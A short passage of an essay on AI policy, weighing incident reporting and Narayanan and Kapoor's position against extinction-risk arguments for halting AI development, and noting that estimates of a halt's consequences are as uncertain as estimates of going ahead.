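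Incident reporting is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, since it would help with ordinary accidents even if the risk of extinction were negligible. The people most worried about AI have a serious objection to stopping there. If their estimates are right, policies modest enough for everyone to accept may be too weak to prevent a catastrophe, and better evidence could come too late. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that halting AI development is also dangerous, because it could concentrate control of AI in a few hands or delay tools that people could use for defense. An official weighing those dangers against the risk of going ahead would need estimates of both, and the estimates of what would happen under a halt are no better than the ones she already has.
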